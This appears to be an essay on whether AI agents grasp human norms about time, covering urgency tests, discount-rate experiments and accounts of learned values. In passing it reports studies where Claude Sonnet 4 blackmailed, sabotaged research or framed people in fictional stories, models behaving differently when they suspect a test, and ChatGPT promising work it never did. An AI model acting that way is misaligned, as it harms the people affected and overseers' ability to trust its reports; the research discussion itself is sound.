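Wang and colleagues call the result temporal empathy, the ability to recognize a user's sense of time and adapt to it. Mimicry is a simpler explanation. In human writing, a short answer often follows a request for a quick one, so a model could learn to be brief without working out how much time that saves. The researchers discuss the link between "quick" and "brief" in an appendix.

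One could test whether a model understands why hurried people want brief answers, or has only learned to give them, by telling it how fast it writes. At 5 tokens a second, cutting 100 tokens saves the user 20 seconds of waiting. At 1,000 tokens a second, it saves a tenth of a second, so only reading time still matters. The user waits for the model's hidden reasoning but doesn't read it, so a model that understood the purpose of brevity should cut that reasoning sharply at the slow speed and hardly at all at the fast one. A model that had only learned the habit would write the same amount at both speeds.

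### When the model itself has to hurry

In another experiment, called BombRush, Wang and colleagues gave models their own deadline. An agent moves one square at a time on an eight-by-eight grid to find a hidden bomb before it goes off. At each step, the software gives the agent a map, the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. The agent replies with a move and its reasoning, and the software deducts time for the text, for example 5 seconds for 500 tokens. Long reasoning may produce a better move, but it leaves less time to reach the bomb.

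The researchers ran four of the models 100 times in each version of the game, including one that replaced the bomb with a treasure and had no time limit. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote about the same amount at every step of the treasure hunt, but wrote less and less as the bomb's countdown ran down. The treasure hunt serves as a control, since an agent might also write less near the end of a search because there is less left to plan.

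The other two models adapted less clearly. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote little from the start and barely changed. The DeepSeek model wrote much less after its first step in every version, including the treasure hunt, but the drop was larger with a bomb.

BombRush comes closer to testing rescaling than the urgency questions do, because the time an agent spends thinking depends on how much it writes. But BombRush fixed the conversion from tokens to seconds in advance. If each token had taken a tenth as much time, an agent that understood the deadline could have reasoned more before each move. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have done so.

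### A smaller reward now or a larger one later

Patience is also a norm about time, and economists and psychologists have a standard way to measure it. They ask people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, which they call an intertemporal choice. From many such choices, they can calculate how much value a reward loses with delay. The usual formula for people is hyperbolic:

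V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and V is the amount today that the person would find equally attractive. The discount rate k measures impatience. If k is zero, the person doesn't mind waiting.

Suppose a person can have $55 today or $75 in 61 days. With a k of 0.013, the $75 is worth about $42 today, so the person takes the $55. With a k of 0.005, it is worth about $57, so the person waits. One answer shows only whether k is above or below about 0.006, but more questions with different amounts and delays narrow it down.

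Under hyperbolic discounting, people can change their minds as a reward gets closer. At a daily discount rate (k) of 0.013, someone prefers $100 today to $120 in 30 days, because the $120 is worth only $86 to them. If both rewards are a year further off, the $100 is worth about $17 and the $120 about $20, so the same person prefers the larger one. With exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage every day, the preference would never switch.

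### How patient are models?

In 2025, researchers had language models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would be indifferent between the two. If a model were indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, for example, money a year away would be worth two thirds as much as money now.

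GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Among the models tested, larger ones fitted the hyperbolic curve better. The researchers left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the result applies only to models that behaved as if they had a discount rate. A hyperbolic curve can be very steep if k is large, so the shape alone doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

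In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured the discount rate k with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The models' rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, which makes the models three to eight times less impatient. In tests from 2024, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. Those models are now far out of date, and the conflicting results may be due as much to differences in method as to differences between the models.

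The low rates don't seem to reflect a stable attitude to waiting. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let models reason before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient. The researchers also changed the smaller model's patience directly by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal computation. This multiplied the odds of a long-term choice over a short-term one by about 3.4, but the quality of the model's text fell when they applied the pattern more strongly.

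### Choosing money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also checked whether models take deadlines into account. They wrote 960 investment questions, each offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. In some, the investor needed results within one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so it was the right choice however patient the investor was.

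Qwen3-4B, the small open model that was the study's main focus, chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases. Its choices split nearly evenly because they depended on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the later reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the researchers swapped the order.

This is largely a weakness of smaller models. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with 29 other models, and those that chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases included the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. Even so, the smaller Claude models seem to have relied on a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines. One such rule would be to always take the earlier money when the question mentions a deadline. That gives the right answer for a deadline of three years, but with a deadline of fifteen years, a model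 following the rule would miss the later payment even though it arrives in time.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices meet the minimum conditions for a consistent preference. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Models that answered without reasoning first often failed. A discount rate fitted to the answers of a model that fails may not describe any preference.

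Reasoning made the choices more consistent and moved them toward the option with the highest expected payoff. Tak and colleagues note that these models still differ from people in several ways, including "a limited representation of monetary depreciation". That fits the low discount rates, because a model that mainly compares the sums will pick the larger one and look patient, even if it barely accounts for the wait.

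### A thousand dollars in a month

With the hyperbolic formula, $1,000 in 30 days is worth the following amounts today:

| Discount rate | k per day | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 0.013 | $719 |
| Models, at most | 0.005 | $870 |
| The human rate multiplied by 600 | 7.8 | about $4 |

The last row uses the speed ratio of 600 from the earlier example. The formula uses only the product of k and D, so multiplying the rate by 600 has the same effect as multiplying the delay by 600. Thirty days become 18,000 days, or about 49 years. An agent that measured the wait by its own working speed would rather have $5 now than $1,000 next month.

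The models in these tests don't do that, since their rates are below the human rate. Doing so would be a mistake, because the payment date doesn't depend on the agent's speed. An agent that manages a user's savings should account for what the delay costs the user. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $1,000 in a month is worth about $996 today. By that standard, a model with a k of 0.005 discounts delayed money far too steeply to manage anyone's savings.

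A low discount rate also doesn't show that a model is patient in the way a person can be. People may want money early because they need it for rent, want to enjoy it soon, or doubt that the later payment will come. The model receives no payment, so it neither waits for the money nor spends it. Its answer could be a calculation, advice to an imagined investor, or a guess at what a sensible person would say.

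The low rate doesn't rule out mimicry either. The human rate of 0.013 comes from people's choices, but models learn from what people write. Much writing about money recommends saving and waiting, so people may be more patient on paper than in practice. A model that copied this advice would then have a lower rate than people do.

It would help to ask models the same questions about their own money, a user's money and an average person's money. Their discount rates might differ, just as models in the AgentTime project adjusted their time estimates to who would do the work. If a model's rate stayed the same, it would probably be applying one general rule about money.

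None of these tests varied the agent's speed. In the urgency test, Wang and colleagues didn't tell the models their own writing speed, and BombRush used one fixed rate. The money experiments varied sums and delays but included no information about how quickly the model works, so they can't show whether a model would become more or less willing to wait if it were 60 or 600 times as fast as a person.

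Money is also a poor reward for that question, and a choice from the agent's own work would be more informative. Suppose a coding agent can deliver a partial repair now or a complete one after ten more minutes of work. If the agent became ten times faster, the complete repair would take one minute, and a waiting user should find the delay easier to accept.

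## Can a norm learned from text be a model's own value?

A coding agent that hands over a partial repair because the user is waiting follows a norm, learned from human writing, against keeping people waiting. The norm could be the agent's own value or a habit it copied. A copied habit may fail in situations for which the writing contains no examples, and people have written very little about how to behave when working 600 times as fast as their colleagues.

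One answer is that models only imitate. Another is that the norm belongs to a character the model plays. On a dispositional account, the answer depends on what the agent does with the norm, regardless of how the agent learned it.

### Imitation

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. Brains don't learn to act this way. A person who watches a colleague speak learns to predict sights and sounds, but to speak they have to send commands to their own mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate the sights and sounds into those commands.

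Byrnes holds that people copy one another because they want to, whether or not they are aware of it. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, and may lose interest after seeing a person they despise do it. A new employee can similarly pick up "give me a day" from colleagues she respects and drop it once it makes her look slow, whereas a pretrained model doesn't choose whom to copy.

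Byrnes attributes 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to imitation and the other 1% to post-training. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model solves a hard proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, the contributions are

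pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

everything later: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits.

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits, slightly less than Byrnes says. But a user would notice the last 8 bits, because they raise the model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to almost one in three. A norm about time might need even fewer. If a pretrained model answered a request with "give me a day" nine times out of ten and started work the tenth time, raising the chance that it starts work from 10% to 99% would take only 3.3 bits. So even if Byrnes is right about where behaviour comes from, post-training could still replace the phrase.

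He acknowledges that a model may not generalize as a person would, and that its training text includes fiction and data dumps as well as ordinary human behaviour. He adds that the 99% figure may no longer hold if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks grows enough.

Byrnes thinks that when a model learns to imitate people, "human-like desires, habits, and beliefs come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour it learns to produce. This seems at least partly right, since a model can better predict what a considerate person will write next if it represents what such a person cares about. From the same text, it could have picked up "give me a day" as a bare phrase and concern for the person waiting as something closer to a motive.

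### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat assistant as a model playing a character. Hidden text at the start of the conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this account, "Give me a day" would be the character's line, and the model would not expect to need a day, just as an actor who says "I leave for Paris tonight" does not expect to travel.

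One of their examples is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which can't look anything up. It may say that France are the world champions. A helpful and knowledgeable person would know better or admit to being unsure, but one would expect this answer from a model playing such a person from the standpoint of 2018. A model that asks for a day may likewise be playing a competent colleague who works at human speed.

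On this account, ChatGPT could only have been making things up or playing someone who has beliefs when it answered "About 2–3 hours" for the spreadsheet it never made. The answer was neither an honest mistake nor a lie, since both require beliefs, which Shanahan and colleagues don't think a dialogue agent literally has. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan notes that the role-play framing lets us use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity". We can call an assistant patient much as we call Hamlet indecisive, without describing the actor who plays him.

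Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a model's statement reflects something it had already decided. A person playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, unless it writes an object down somewhere, such as in hidden reasoning. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The same check works for a time estimate. If a model asks for an hour in one version of a reply and a week in the next, it probably hadn't settled on an estimate before writing either. Matching replies would be weaker evidence that it had, because a stock phrase also comes out the same every time.

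Their paper is about base models, which have only been pretrained. Post-training now gives assistants a much more settled character, although Anthropic has since proposed a related theory, the persona selection model, to explain why assistants behave like people. There are signs that the model and the character can still differ. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional story where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

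A researcher could do the same with time by asking how long "Claude", "you" or an assistant with another name should wait before sending a reminder. Different answers would suggest the norm belongs to a particular character.

Whether a norm is the model's own value may not matter much to the people around an agent. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role play affects the world, for example through email. A reminder that arrives after 144 seconds interrupts a colleague either way. The colleague needs to know whether the character will behave the same way in next week's job.

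### What the agent does with the norm

On the dispositional account, a norm is an agent's own if it guides the agent's actions across many kinds of situation and responds to reasons. It doesn't matter whether the agent learned the norm from experience, a teacher or web pages.

An agent that holds the norm against keeping people waiting should answer a hurried user briefly, start a slow test before the user sits down to work, and warn a colleague early that a file will be late. It should also stop hurrying when there is no reason to. If nobody will open a report until Monday, the agent doesn't need to finish it on Friday afternoon and could spend the extra time checking it. If it then learns that a client needs the report on Saturday, it has a reason to hurry again, even though nobody has used the word "hurry".

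A model that has only learned to write less after "I'm in a hurry" would miss both changes. Wang and colleagues' urgency test varied only that kind of wording, so it can't show whether a model has learned the habit or the norm. The answer may also be a matter of degree, since a model might respond to such reasons in chat but ignore them when it works as an agent.

The obvious objection to the imitation account is that people learn norms by imitation too. A child says "just a minute" long before she can tell the time, because her parents say it. We still consider her punctuality as an adult her own. Byrnes could reply that the child wasn't copying passively, because she wanted to fit in with her parents. In his view, innate social drives make people care about the norms they see others follow.

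That difference in how the learning works doesn't settle whether the resulting norm is the learner's own value. People also pick up an accent from those around them, partly because they want to fit in, and an accent isn't a value. An adult's punctuality differs from her accent because reasons can change it. She will be late for dinner to help someone who has fallen in the street, but nothing she learns about her vowels will change them. "Give me a day" looks more like an accent when an agent keeps saying it after finishing three similar jobs in minutes. The agent's willingness to drop an unnecessary delay when someone is waiting could still be a value.

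The dispositional account may seem too permissive, because an imitator could also learn to respond to reasons from human text. A good enough imitator would relax when told that nobody will look until Monday, because people do. In familiar cases it might be impossible to tell this imitator from an agent with the value, and it isn't clear that the imitator would lack anything important. The two should behave differently where there is little human behaviour to imitate. No employee has ever worked 600 times as fast as the person reviewing the work, so norms about time are an unusually good way to tell them apart. These norms will become less useful for this as models train on more text about fast AI agents.

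### Never having waited

A text-based model doesn't run while a user is silent, which seems to rule out patience, at least in the ordinary sense. A patient person wants something sooner, minds the delay, and puts up with it. A model that is still polite after eight hours of silence hasn't had to put up with the delay, just as a person who dislikes chocolate doesn't need self-control to refuse it.

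An agent in a loop comes a little closer to patience. Each time it checks whether a long job has finished, it uses tokens and fills more of its context, and it may have a deadline. If it still lets the job run instead of killing it and submitting something worse, it does roughly what a patient person does, whether or not it feels anything.

The norm "don't keep people waiting" concerns other people's waiting, so holding it doesn't require having waited oneself. A dentist who has never had toothache can still make room in her day for a patient in pain, because she knows what toothache does to people and cares about it. Human writing describes at length what waiting does to people, from boredom in a queue to fear before a test result. A model may misjudge some of this, since people probably write more about memorable waits than ordinary ones. The norm does require concern for others, which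 the model may or may not have.

The model does lack a reminder that someone is waiting. When a person keeps a friend waiting for 20 minutes, the same 20 minutes pass for both of them, and the person may start to feel bad and hurry up. The ChatGPT user waited about a month for a radio play, but that month did not pass for the model. Because the model does not run between messages, even sincere concern for the user could not have affected it during the wait.

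### An AI that learns while time passes

Byrnes expects what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) to replace language models eventually. It would learn continuously through reinforcement, without imitating text. Its desires would come from reward signals, as human desires come partly from hunger and pain. Nobody has invented such a system, and Byrnes's forecast may be wrong, but the idea is a useful contrast to language models.

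A brain-like AI would probably have some sense of delay. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues on a podcast published by The Transmitter (2025) that timing is "a universal property of neural circuits" rather than a specialized function of the brain. If the same is true of a brain-like AI, it wouldn't need anyone to write the time into its context. But its internal timing would run at the speed of its hardware.

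Reinforcement learning shows what could follow. A common formula values a reward r that arrives after n steps at

V = γⁿ r,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The formula counts steps, not seconds. Suppose that at human speed, an hour's delay costs the AI 1% of a reward's value. If the same AI runs 600 times as fast, an hour contains 600 times as many steps, and the fraction that remains is

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002.

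The hour now costs it nearly all of the value, and a delay of six seconds costs it 1%.

An AI like this would shorten the deadlines for its own work without anyone telling it to, which is often right. It would also be inclined to shorten waits that should stay on human time. Even if it had learned from experience that a colleague takes a day to reply, it would discount a reply a day away as heavily as one 600 days away at human speed, so it would tend to send the reminder after 144 seconds. Its designers could prevent this by discounting for each second instead of each step, so that a faster computer wouldn't make the AI less patient.

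A brain-like AI could be patient in the full sense, because it would give something up by waiting, but it would not necessarily be considerate. Byrnes imagines someone without social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes, but does not come to feel that one ought to queue. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would see people the same way unless its designers wrote a reward function that made it care about others and their norms, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

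If he is right, such an AI would sense delay but lack the concern that makes people avoid keeping others waiting. A language model has never felt a delay, but it may have learned some of that concern from text.

### Human concepts for a new kind of agent

Anthropic's constitution uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning "to draw on human concepts by default", given how much of its training relied on human text. Anthropic also thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable in themselves.

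The constitution, though, describes advanced models as "a genuinely novel kind of entity," according to The Decoder, and says Claude should explore its own existence with curiosity rather than see itself as a science-fiction robot or a digital human. Claude would say that it needs a day because it inherited human concepts of time, but this curiosity should lead it to ask whether it really does.

Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The company now holds that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways, so that they can use good judgment in new situations. It is trying to give Claude a disposition to respond to the reasons behind its norms. Whether this works is partly an empirical question.

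### Do trained values carry over?

No published experiment seems to have tested this for norms about time. The closest evidence is about blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in stories where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Without extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

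| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar stories in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar stories in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone hardly helped, even though the examples closely resembled the test. The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much of the other material, although the user faced the dilemma in them and Claude only discussed it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution.

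Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments mostly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now old, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

Training in only one setting may not carry over to others. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training took place in chats without tools. In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues say they think this is largely why the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and misbehaved when it ran as an agent. A model that had learned in chat not to promise work "by tomorrow" might likewise fall back on the phrase when it runs as a coding agent.

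Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which also include training that failed to carry over, but it suggests that the success with ethical advice is not yet typical.

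Well-chosen training can carry over further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten failures already had public benchmarks to improve on, but norms about waiting and reminding have none.

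Tests can also give the wrong impression of what a model will do in use. In one study in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The same source points out that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so any claim that a norm guides an agent "across situations" rests on a sample of them.

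Norms about time are also harder to apply to new situations than a norm against blackmail. Blackmail is wrong however fast the parties act, so the model can apply the same rule everywhere. With a norm about waiting, the model has to keep the purpose but change the duration. If a model learned to wait a day before reminding a person and then also waited a day before reminding a fast AI agent, its training would have generalized widely but produced the wrong behavior.

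*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests how one might teach a model the purpose of a norm. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers trained models on documents about their intended values. Two models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

One could run the same kind of experiment with reminders. One copy of a model would read that waiting a day gives people time to answer, and another would read that waiting a day is simply the custom. Both would then train on the same examples, in which an agent waits a day before reminding a person. If the explanation shapes what they learn, then when the recipient is an AI agent with a five-minute job, the first copy should send a reminder within minutes and the second should wait until the next day.
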